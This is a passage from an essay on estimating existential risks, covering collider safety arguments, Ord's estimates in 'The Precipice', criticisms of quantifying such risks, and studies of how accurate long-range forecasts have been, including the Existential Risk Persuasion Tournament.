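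Thomas relies on the disputed premise that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Still, the burden of proof now seems to be on anyone who wants to raise an estimate because of the anthropic shadow. A more ordinary problem remains, because the past frequency of an event that has never happened is zero. That is almost certainly too low an estimate of its probability, just as it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

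This debate has done little to weaken the limits on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, worried about selection effects, tested several models of how long a species takes to produce anyone who can study its past. In the simplest, where this happens by chance at a constant rate, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. They became useless only in models where it was practically impossible for this to happen early. Thomas argues that even those models don't weaken the limits, because a long wait for the first scientists is also a long period without extinction, which is good evidence of a low extinction rate.

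### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A limit of 1 in 14,000 is modest compared with the numbers that some safety reports contain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have calculated the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

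P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first half of the formula gives just under one in a billion. The second gives 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

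A mistake in a moderate estimate could as easily have made it too high as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Allowing for such mistakes is unimportant for most everyday risks, such as a house fire, where an extra one-in-a-million chance is not worth anyone's time. It is worth the time when the extra chance is of a billion deaths.

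Is a 1 in 1,000 chance of error too pessimistic? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers also never reach the point of retraction. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds:

- The theory can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.
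- The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all correct. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 99.7 percent chance of being sound. Careful work on extinction can also contain small errors. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall wrote that eruptions every 17,000 years exceed their limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, but a rate of 1 in 17,000 a year is below that limit. The error does not affect their conclusions.

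The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, because there is usually no evidence for estimating it. Changing this value in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion, only twice the report's own figure. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing that an extremely small estimate shouldn't be trusted than for replacing it.

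Ord and colleagues apply the argument to their own work. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should accept such reports' figures, the weighted average of the two views would still be about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure. They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that no known mechanism connects dropping the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one.

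### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when they built high-energy particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions without destroying the Moon or the stars.

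An analysis central to RHIC's safety report put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the analysis was supposed to measure.

They also describe a flaw that they regard as proven. The safety case had treated Earth's survival as straightforward evidence of safety, and the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the possible selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom combined their upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years with an estimate that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, which gave a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

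If Thomas is right about selection effects, the original argument didn't have that flaw and the correction was unnecessary. The example still supports the general point, since one side or the other made a mistake about the end of the world in a scientific publication. Kent also pointed out that the physicists who proposed the factor of 1,000 had said it might be only 10 on cautious assumptions, which would make the limit 100 times weaker. He added that even a one-in-a-trillion risk is not obviously acceptable when people choose to create it, because the loss would include all future generations.

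The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it would create black holes. Physicists never published a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main safety analysis, told an FHI conference that the probability was below 10^(−40). No one could be that sure of an argument about untested physics. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the probability of disaster from flawed reasoning would be 10^(−18), which is 10^22 times his upper bound.

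The written analysis, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, was better than that figure suggests, because it did not depend on a single argument:

1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should usually carry an electric charge, so Earth would have stopped some of them already without coming to harm.
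3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. Arguments about the same physics are never fully independent, but Ord and colleagues agree that the arguments combined are much stronger than any one of them.

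They still thought the report should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the knowledge gained from the LHC. With about 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but by the survival formula, a record that short rules out only very large yearly risks.

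### Errors that everyone shares

Independence also matters in insurance. Insurers use computer models of hurricanes, earthquakes and floods to decide how much to charge and how much money to hold in reserve, and a few specialist companies supply most of these models. A flaw in one popular model can therefore lead many insurers to make the same mistake at once. FHI and the insurer Amlin studied this danger in a joint project and called it the systemic risk of modelling.

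Suppose five insurers each use a model with a 5 percent chance of badly underestimating hurricane losses. If the models are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 20. Each company's own risk is the same in both cases, so no company would notice the difference from its own accounts alone.

Rules can make this worse if they push companies towards the same approved models. In *A Simulation of the Insurance Industry*, Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and Doyne Farmer modelled a market of competing insurers and found that defaults became more common when the companies relied on too few risk models. They suggested that regulators should encourage insurers to use a variety of models.

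Estimates of existential risk have a similar weakness, because the people who make them often know one another, read the same few books and answer the same surveys. If ten such people all give a figure near 10 percent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent investigations reaching the same figure would be.

### The estimates in *The Precipice*

Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They cover the chance of any existential catastrophe, including extinction, in the hundred years after publication.

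| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
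| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

He warned that each figure could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. In making the estimates, he also allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. Without a serious response, he thought the total would be nearer 1 in 3.

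The evidence for these figures varies widely. The total for natural risks is consistent with the survival record, since the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for the genus *Homo* is about 1 in 8,700 per century. Astronomers have also tracked nearly all the largest asteroids that come near Earth. No comparable record supports the estimates for engineered pandemics or AI, which together with the unforeseen risks make up most of the total risk.

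For AI, Ord started from the view, common among experts, that there was about a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task within the century. He then put the chance that humanity would lose control of its future in that case at about 20 percent:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Raising the first number could at most double the estimate. The second number could be 1 percent or 80 percent without contradicting any data, and that range would take the estimate from 0.5 percent to 40 percent. Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have also changed since he wrote. If the researchers who now expect such machines by the 2040s are right, the first number should be much closer to 100 percent, and the estimate would rise towards 20 percent unless the second number fell.

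In a 2024 talk called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the main risks. He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because very high emissions had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He described changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. For example, he noted that AI systems trained on human writing might absorb human values more easily than the game-playing agents he had previously had in mind, but that companies were now racing one another.

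### Objections to putting numbers on these risks

In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers had used to quantify existential hazards, from expert surveys to mathematical models. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its cost and its usefulness to policymakers, and found that none was best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that people working on existential risk often quoted figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. After several citations, readers can mistake a number from an informal questionnaire for a finding. The 19 percent chance of extinction from FHI's own 2008 survey could easily be misread this way.

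In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argued more broadly that a small and unrepresentative group had defined the field, and that its members' values affected which futures counted as catastrophes. Some of them might consider a future in which humanity never settles space an existential catastrophe, while many other people would consider it a good outcome. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the likelihood of every event and still give different probabilities of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also objected to treating hazards one at a time, because a war, a famine and a failing government may be far more dangerous together than separate estimates suggest.

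Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself, argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that Ord and others give figures for the risks from climate change and engineered pandemics without showing in enough detail how either could cause human extinction. This is hard to show because, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A disease that killed 99 percent of people would still leave about 80 million alive.

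Thorstad's demand for a mechanism is fair, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of safety for a technology that doesn't exist yet than for a volcano. In 1930, for example, nobody could have explained how a single bomb might destroy a city. But if forecasters can always appeal to dangers that nobody can describe, no evidence could lower their estimates.

The usual reply to these critics is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still act on an implicit one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide using the probabilities available, which are often imprecise, disputed and based on expert judgement.

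A decision about reducing a risk can imply an estimate of its probability. Suppose a country of 70 million people normally spends up to $2 million to save a life. Its government turns down a $10 billion programme that would halve the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in the country. If the risk is p, the programme would save 35 million × p lives on average, which at $2 million each are worth $70 trillion × p. Refusing makes sense only if p is below 1 in 7,000, so the government has acted as if it is, even if nobody there considered that figure.

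This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving out the number avoids the judgement, but a weaker defence of single figures such as 1 in 10. The minister needs only some reason to think that the risk is above or below 1 in 7,000, and a range would often provide one. Ranges would also preserve a difference that is lost in the table in *The Precipice*. Astronomers could defend Ord's figure for asteroids with a catalogue of orbits, whereas his figure for AI is one careful person's opinion, but the table gives both as single round figures.

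## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can check the estimates in *The Precipice* until 2120, but many older forecasts have reached their target dates, and a few researchers have checked them. The success rates they report range from 14 to 76 percent, partly because they used very different scoring methods.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, her score is:

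(f − x)²

Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who answers 50 percent every time always scores 0.25.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100 percent, it is a worse 0.3.

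The score also shows what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Take all the events to which she gave the same probability f, and let s be the share of them that happened. Her average score on them is:

(f − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first part measures calibration and is zero if 70 percent of her "70 percent" events happened. The second part, called refinement, is small if she has sorted events into groups in which nearly all or almost none happened.

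### The Year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent received an average rating of at least "okay", which he counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

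Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90 percent chance, their average score was:

(0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. If they had given each innovation a 45 percent chance, they would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.25, but their list would not have helped anyone work out which innovations to prepare for.

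Kahn and Wiener didn't give a probability for each item. They said only that they would probably accept more than nine in ten of the forecasts on the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser supports his reading with their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have put the items on the first list above 83 percent.

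Most old forecasts can't be scored even this well. In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for a large and varied set of long-range forecasts that someone had checked well, and didn't find one. Vague wording and missing probabilities were part of the problem, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For example, people checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 had to do some guesswork, because their two sources gave figures for other years but not for 2000.

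Even precise forecasts reveal little about a forecaster's skill if nobody knows how hard they were to get right. Anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, for example that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat a simple alternative, such as extending the current trend or polling educated people at the time. Researchers can rarely make that comparison for old forecasts.

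Verbal probabilities can also mislead the people who rely on them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the man who wrote those words had meant odds of three to one against.

### Why the success rates disagree

Fye and colleagues (2013) checked technology forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of that year. For example, someone who predicted in 1980 that a technology would arrive in 2000 was right if it arrived between 1994 and 2006. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time. Longer ones succeeded only 14 percent of the time, even though their margin was wider in years.

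Open Philanthropy then commissioned a similar study by Mullins (2018), of the consultancy BryceTech, covering at least 400 forecasts for ten or more years ahead. The study was seriously flawed because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990 was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5 percent, but it was marked wrong because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, just outside the permitted margin. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study. Mullins had modelled it on the one by Fye and colleagues, so the 14 percent may be too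 low for similar reasons.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of which was an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judges for each statement. Scores ranged from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true, with partial credit in between, and averaged 0.76.

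This test was more generous. A technology counted if any country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, however early. Kott and Perconti had also removed vague statements and deleted caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". One of the 81 statements says that electromagnetic guns will operate on a gunship, and another says they will not be available on ground or air platforms, so at least one was bound to be wrong and the other had a good chance of being right. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded that such forecasts can help in planning military research. They acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that arrived without being predicted in their sources.

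In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) chose three science-fiction writers who were not famous for accurate predictions, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to check their forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, picked out hundreds of predictions and had people score them. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

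| Who checked the forecasts | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts naming a year | 11 or more | Happened close to that year | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* | 33 | Average rating of at least "okay" | 45% |
| Arb, for Karnofsky | Asimov: 52 with a clear result | 30 or more | Correct or incorrect | 44% |
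| Arb, for Karnofsky | Clarke: 277 with a clear result | 30 or more | Correct or incorrect | 47% |
| Arb, for Karnofsky | Heinlein: 60 with a clear result | 30 or more | Correct or incorrect | 32% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 30 | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The results for the writers leave out ambiguous cases. Counting those as failures would lower Asimov's rate from 44 to 35 percent. Some verdicts are also debatable. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, a reader pointed out that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away, although the first person reached orbit in 1961.

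Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on telephone screens. He thinks the three writers did about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making little effort, and that today's more careful forecasts about AI deserve more trust. He had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer. The writer Dan Luu disagrees. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the EA Forum, Luu considers the record of futurists quite bad overall and sees it as a reason to doubt current longtermist predictions.

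A success rate can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how hard the predictions were. Arb rated their difficulty, and on the hardest ones Asimov was right 10 times out of 21 and Heinlein once out of 17. But the raters already knew the outcomes, which are hard to ignore when judging how surprising a prediction was when it was made.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject of the forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, statements about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern in *The Year 2000*, where about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. He suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Bostrom's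 hardware forecast succeeded for the same reason.

Kott and Perconti scored only whether the predicted devices existed, partly because adoption depends on markets and politics, which they wanted to keep separate. Their 0.87 therefore does not measure whether anyone foresaw how the devices would change armies, let alone societies, so it is less encouraging for forecasts about AI than it might seem.

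### Twenty-five years later

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has probably done more than anyone to test expert forecasts of politics. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and occasional lucky hits. He later found some evidence in his own files. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

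Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change, through war, negotiation or secession, in each of 40 cases. Tetlock and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success.

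The table shows the average Brier scores. The last column is the score for giving every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and period | Share that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Average rate for every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
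| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than other well-educated forecasters, however far ahead they were predicting. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that did become nuclear powers, while the non-experts gave 52 percent. The experts also gave lower chances than the non-experts to the countries that didn't, so they weren't just predicting proliferation everywhere. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

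Experts on borders did no better than anyone else, and the average error on that subject grew two and a half times as quickly per year. Part of this growth is due to the questions rather than the forecasters, since more borders change in 25 years than in five, and the error from simply predicting the average rate grows too. It is fairer to compare the forecasts with that error. At 25 years the nuclear experts' error was still only half as large as the error from predicting the average rate, but the border forecasts were barely better than the average rate.

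In a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues say the results undercut the common claim that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists. The results do so on only one of the two subjects, and the evidence is thin. The experts' success depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and only 15 of the forecasters were proliferation experts. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this in the main paper, which they call a modest proof of concept. The forecasters had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero.

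Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate further into the future. In 1999 he made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that about as many of those for 2009 were right as wrong, while the wrong ones for 2019 outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one. These two sets are easier to compare than predictions made by different people at different times, though those for 2019 may also have been bolder.

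### From betting markets to tournaments

When forecasters bet on their predictions, the payouts show who was right, so no historian has to score the forecasts later. Hanson had promoted prediction markets, which work this way, since around 1990, long before his association with FHI. In these markets, people trade a share that pays $1 if an event happens. If the share costs 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30 percent, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

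Prediction markets work less well for distant events. At 5 percent interest, a share certain to pay a dollar in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents today, so few traders would bother to correct a small error in its price. A market on human extinction has the further problem that no winner could collect.

After working at FHI, Jason Matheny joined IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, and started a programme in which teams competed from 2011 to 2015 to make the most accurate forecasts. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year grouped together the most accurate 2 percent or so, whom it called superforecasters.

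Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. On the few that looked about a year ahead, Open Philanthropy notes that ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the more likely outcome. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods, but forecasts of only a year can't show whether it does.

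The project's methods required questions that would soon have answers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which FHI published in 2022, Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions without early answers. Forecasters predict what other skilled forecasters will say, so they can be scored immediately. The idea is that if forecasters expect the others to be careful and well informed, their best way to predict the others' answers is to work out a careful answer themselves.

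Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to make an effort on questions about 2100, but it rewards them for agreeing with each other rather than for being right. If the whole group makes the same mistake, as insurers might if they all relied on the same hurricane model, a forecaster who also makes it gets the best score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried these ideas in a tournament from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

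The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, they worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and participants could update their forecasts again. Participants had to explain their reasoning in writing and could earn money for persuading others.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
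|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are AI experts. The two groups disagreed by a factor of about eight on that question, and months of discussion hardly moved either of them. People who share their evidence and trust one another's judgement should converge. These participants had access to the same arguments, so they probably disagreed about something more basic, such as how much weight to give a novel argument with no track record.

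*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favours superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risks over specialists'. One reason it gives is that people who gave lower probabilities were better at predicting what others would say, but this is weak support, for the reason just given. Another is a small record of past performance from a survey by David Rhys Bernard, in which forecasters predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Superforecasters were better than academics at estimating the range in which the results would fall.

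The report also checks expert estimates of the chance that various groups would carry out attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle of the experts' ranges implied 2.75 attacks and the top implied 5.4, but only one seems to have happened. This is weak evidence that the experts exaggerated, because if attacks happen independently and the true average is 2.75, there will be one or none about a quarter of the time. Only the top of the range is hard to reconcile with the outcome, since an average of 5.4 would produce one attack or none about 3 percent of the time.

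### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions had known answers within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. However, both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

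| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

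Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change less than excited people expect, but here that assumption made their forecasts less accurate. The experts did better, though they still gave these outcomes an average chance of only about 25 percent.

The Institute's later panel of AI experts made the same kind of mistake about hard programming problems. In its 2026 report on the panel, the Institute said recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts could have learned from the 2025 results, so the repeated error is a reason to expect faster progress than they forecast, at least on tests of this kind.

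The results on the four AI questions are less of a reason to side with the experts on extinction. The questions aren't independent, because one unexpected burst of progress could explain all of the results. They also concern how fast AI improves. Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the chance that machines would outperform people by the chance that humanity would then lose control. Scores on mathematics tests are evidence about the first number, but someone who predicted every score correctly could still be badly wrong about the second.

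### What short-range accuracy says about 2100

The best direct evidence comes from the forecasts that Tetlock's 1997 group made about nuclear war. The proliferation experts gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, while the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But for the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had been more accurate would have made little difference to a forecast for 2097.

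The experts may also have been lucky. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 25 years would still have been about 28 percent. Had a war broken out in the first decade, the same forecasts would have given the experts a worse score than the non-experts, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the same problem applies to any disaster that the best forecasters consider less likely than everyone else does.

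They recommend a different scoring rule for such risks, the logarithmic rule. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability f scores −ln(f), and lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance, another gives it 1 in 100,000, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 11.5. The logarithmic rule therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero.

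A long record of short-range forecasts can still expose bad habits such as overconfidence. If a forecaster's "90 percent" events happen half the time, there is little reason to accept her 90 percent for 2100. Near-term questions can also test the steps of an argument, for instance whether AI systems learn to do research when someone predicts they will. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a discussion of one tournament's early results, suggests that long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. That is a fair description of the extinction estimates, since forecasters have no well-understood causes or comparable cases to base them on, but it is too harsh for the nuclear experts of 1988 and 1997, who understood the causes and had a list of countries to compare.

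Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence of which group's forecast was better. Suppose someone today thinks the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate of extinction risk and the experts' 6 percent are equally likely to be right. Survival has a 99 percent chance under the first estimate and a 94 percent chance under the second, so if humanity survives, she should raise her confidence in the superforecasters' estimate only from 50 percent to 51.

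## Planning when the date is unknown

People have to plan long before they can know whose forecast was right. In much of its work, FHI therefore looked for conclusions that would hold whether a technology arrived in ten years or in eighty. The institute called this field macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. Sandberg recalls that one of the institute's earliest discussions was about how to choose research topics, and that the researchers decided to leave many worthy ones to other people or to the future.

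### Considerations that reverse a plan

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls an idea or fact a crucial consideration if it would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, rather than merely adjust them. He gives the example of a hiker who is working out her route and how much water to carry when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. Her earlier calculations are then useless, because she no longer knows which way is north.

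He then asks whether people should fund nanotechnology of the kind Drexler described. Each step changes the advice:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't fund it, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
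5. Fund it at once, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier has less knowledge to build on, so it takes longer and leaves more time for preparation.
6. Oppose the funding, because superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the danger from AI. If humanity must face both, it should face AI first.
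7. Don't oppose the funding after all, because that would antagonise the scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safer.

None of these steps requires knowing the date, though the sixth requires a view about which of two technologies should come first. Like the technological completion conjecture, it also assumes that people will eventually develop both.

Bostrom sees no reason to think that the seventh step is the last. If six arguments in a row each looked convincing until the next one appeared, the seventh doesn't deserve much confidence either. He suggests that such reversals are less common in private life because billions of people have already tried to live well and learned from the results, while nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation.

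Chess programs have a similar difficulty, since they can't calculate every possible game to the end. They look some moves ahead and then score the position by simple features, such as how many pieces each side has left. Bostrom proposes a similar shortcut for humanity, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He presents it only as a rule of thumb, and it would give the wrong answer if, for example, avoiding a future far worse than extinction meant accepting a slightly higher risk of extinction. He doesn't dwell on another weakness, which is that nobody can test maxipok the way programmers test a scoring rule on thousands of finished games.

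### When one factor is vastly larger

The reasoning behind maxipok goes back to *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom (2003) argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay is a huge loss. He still concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety before speed.

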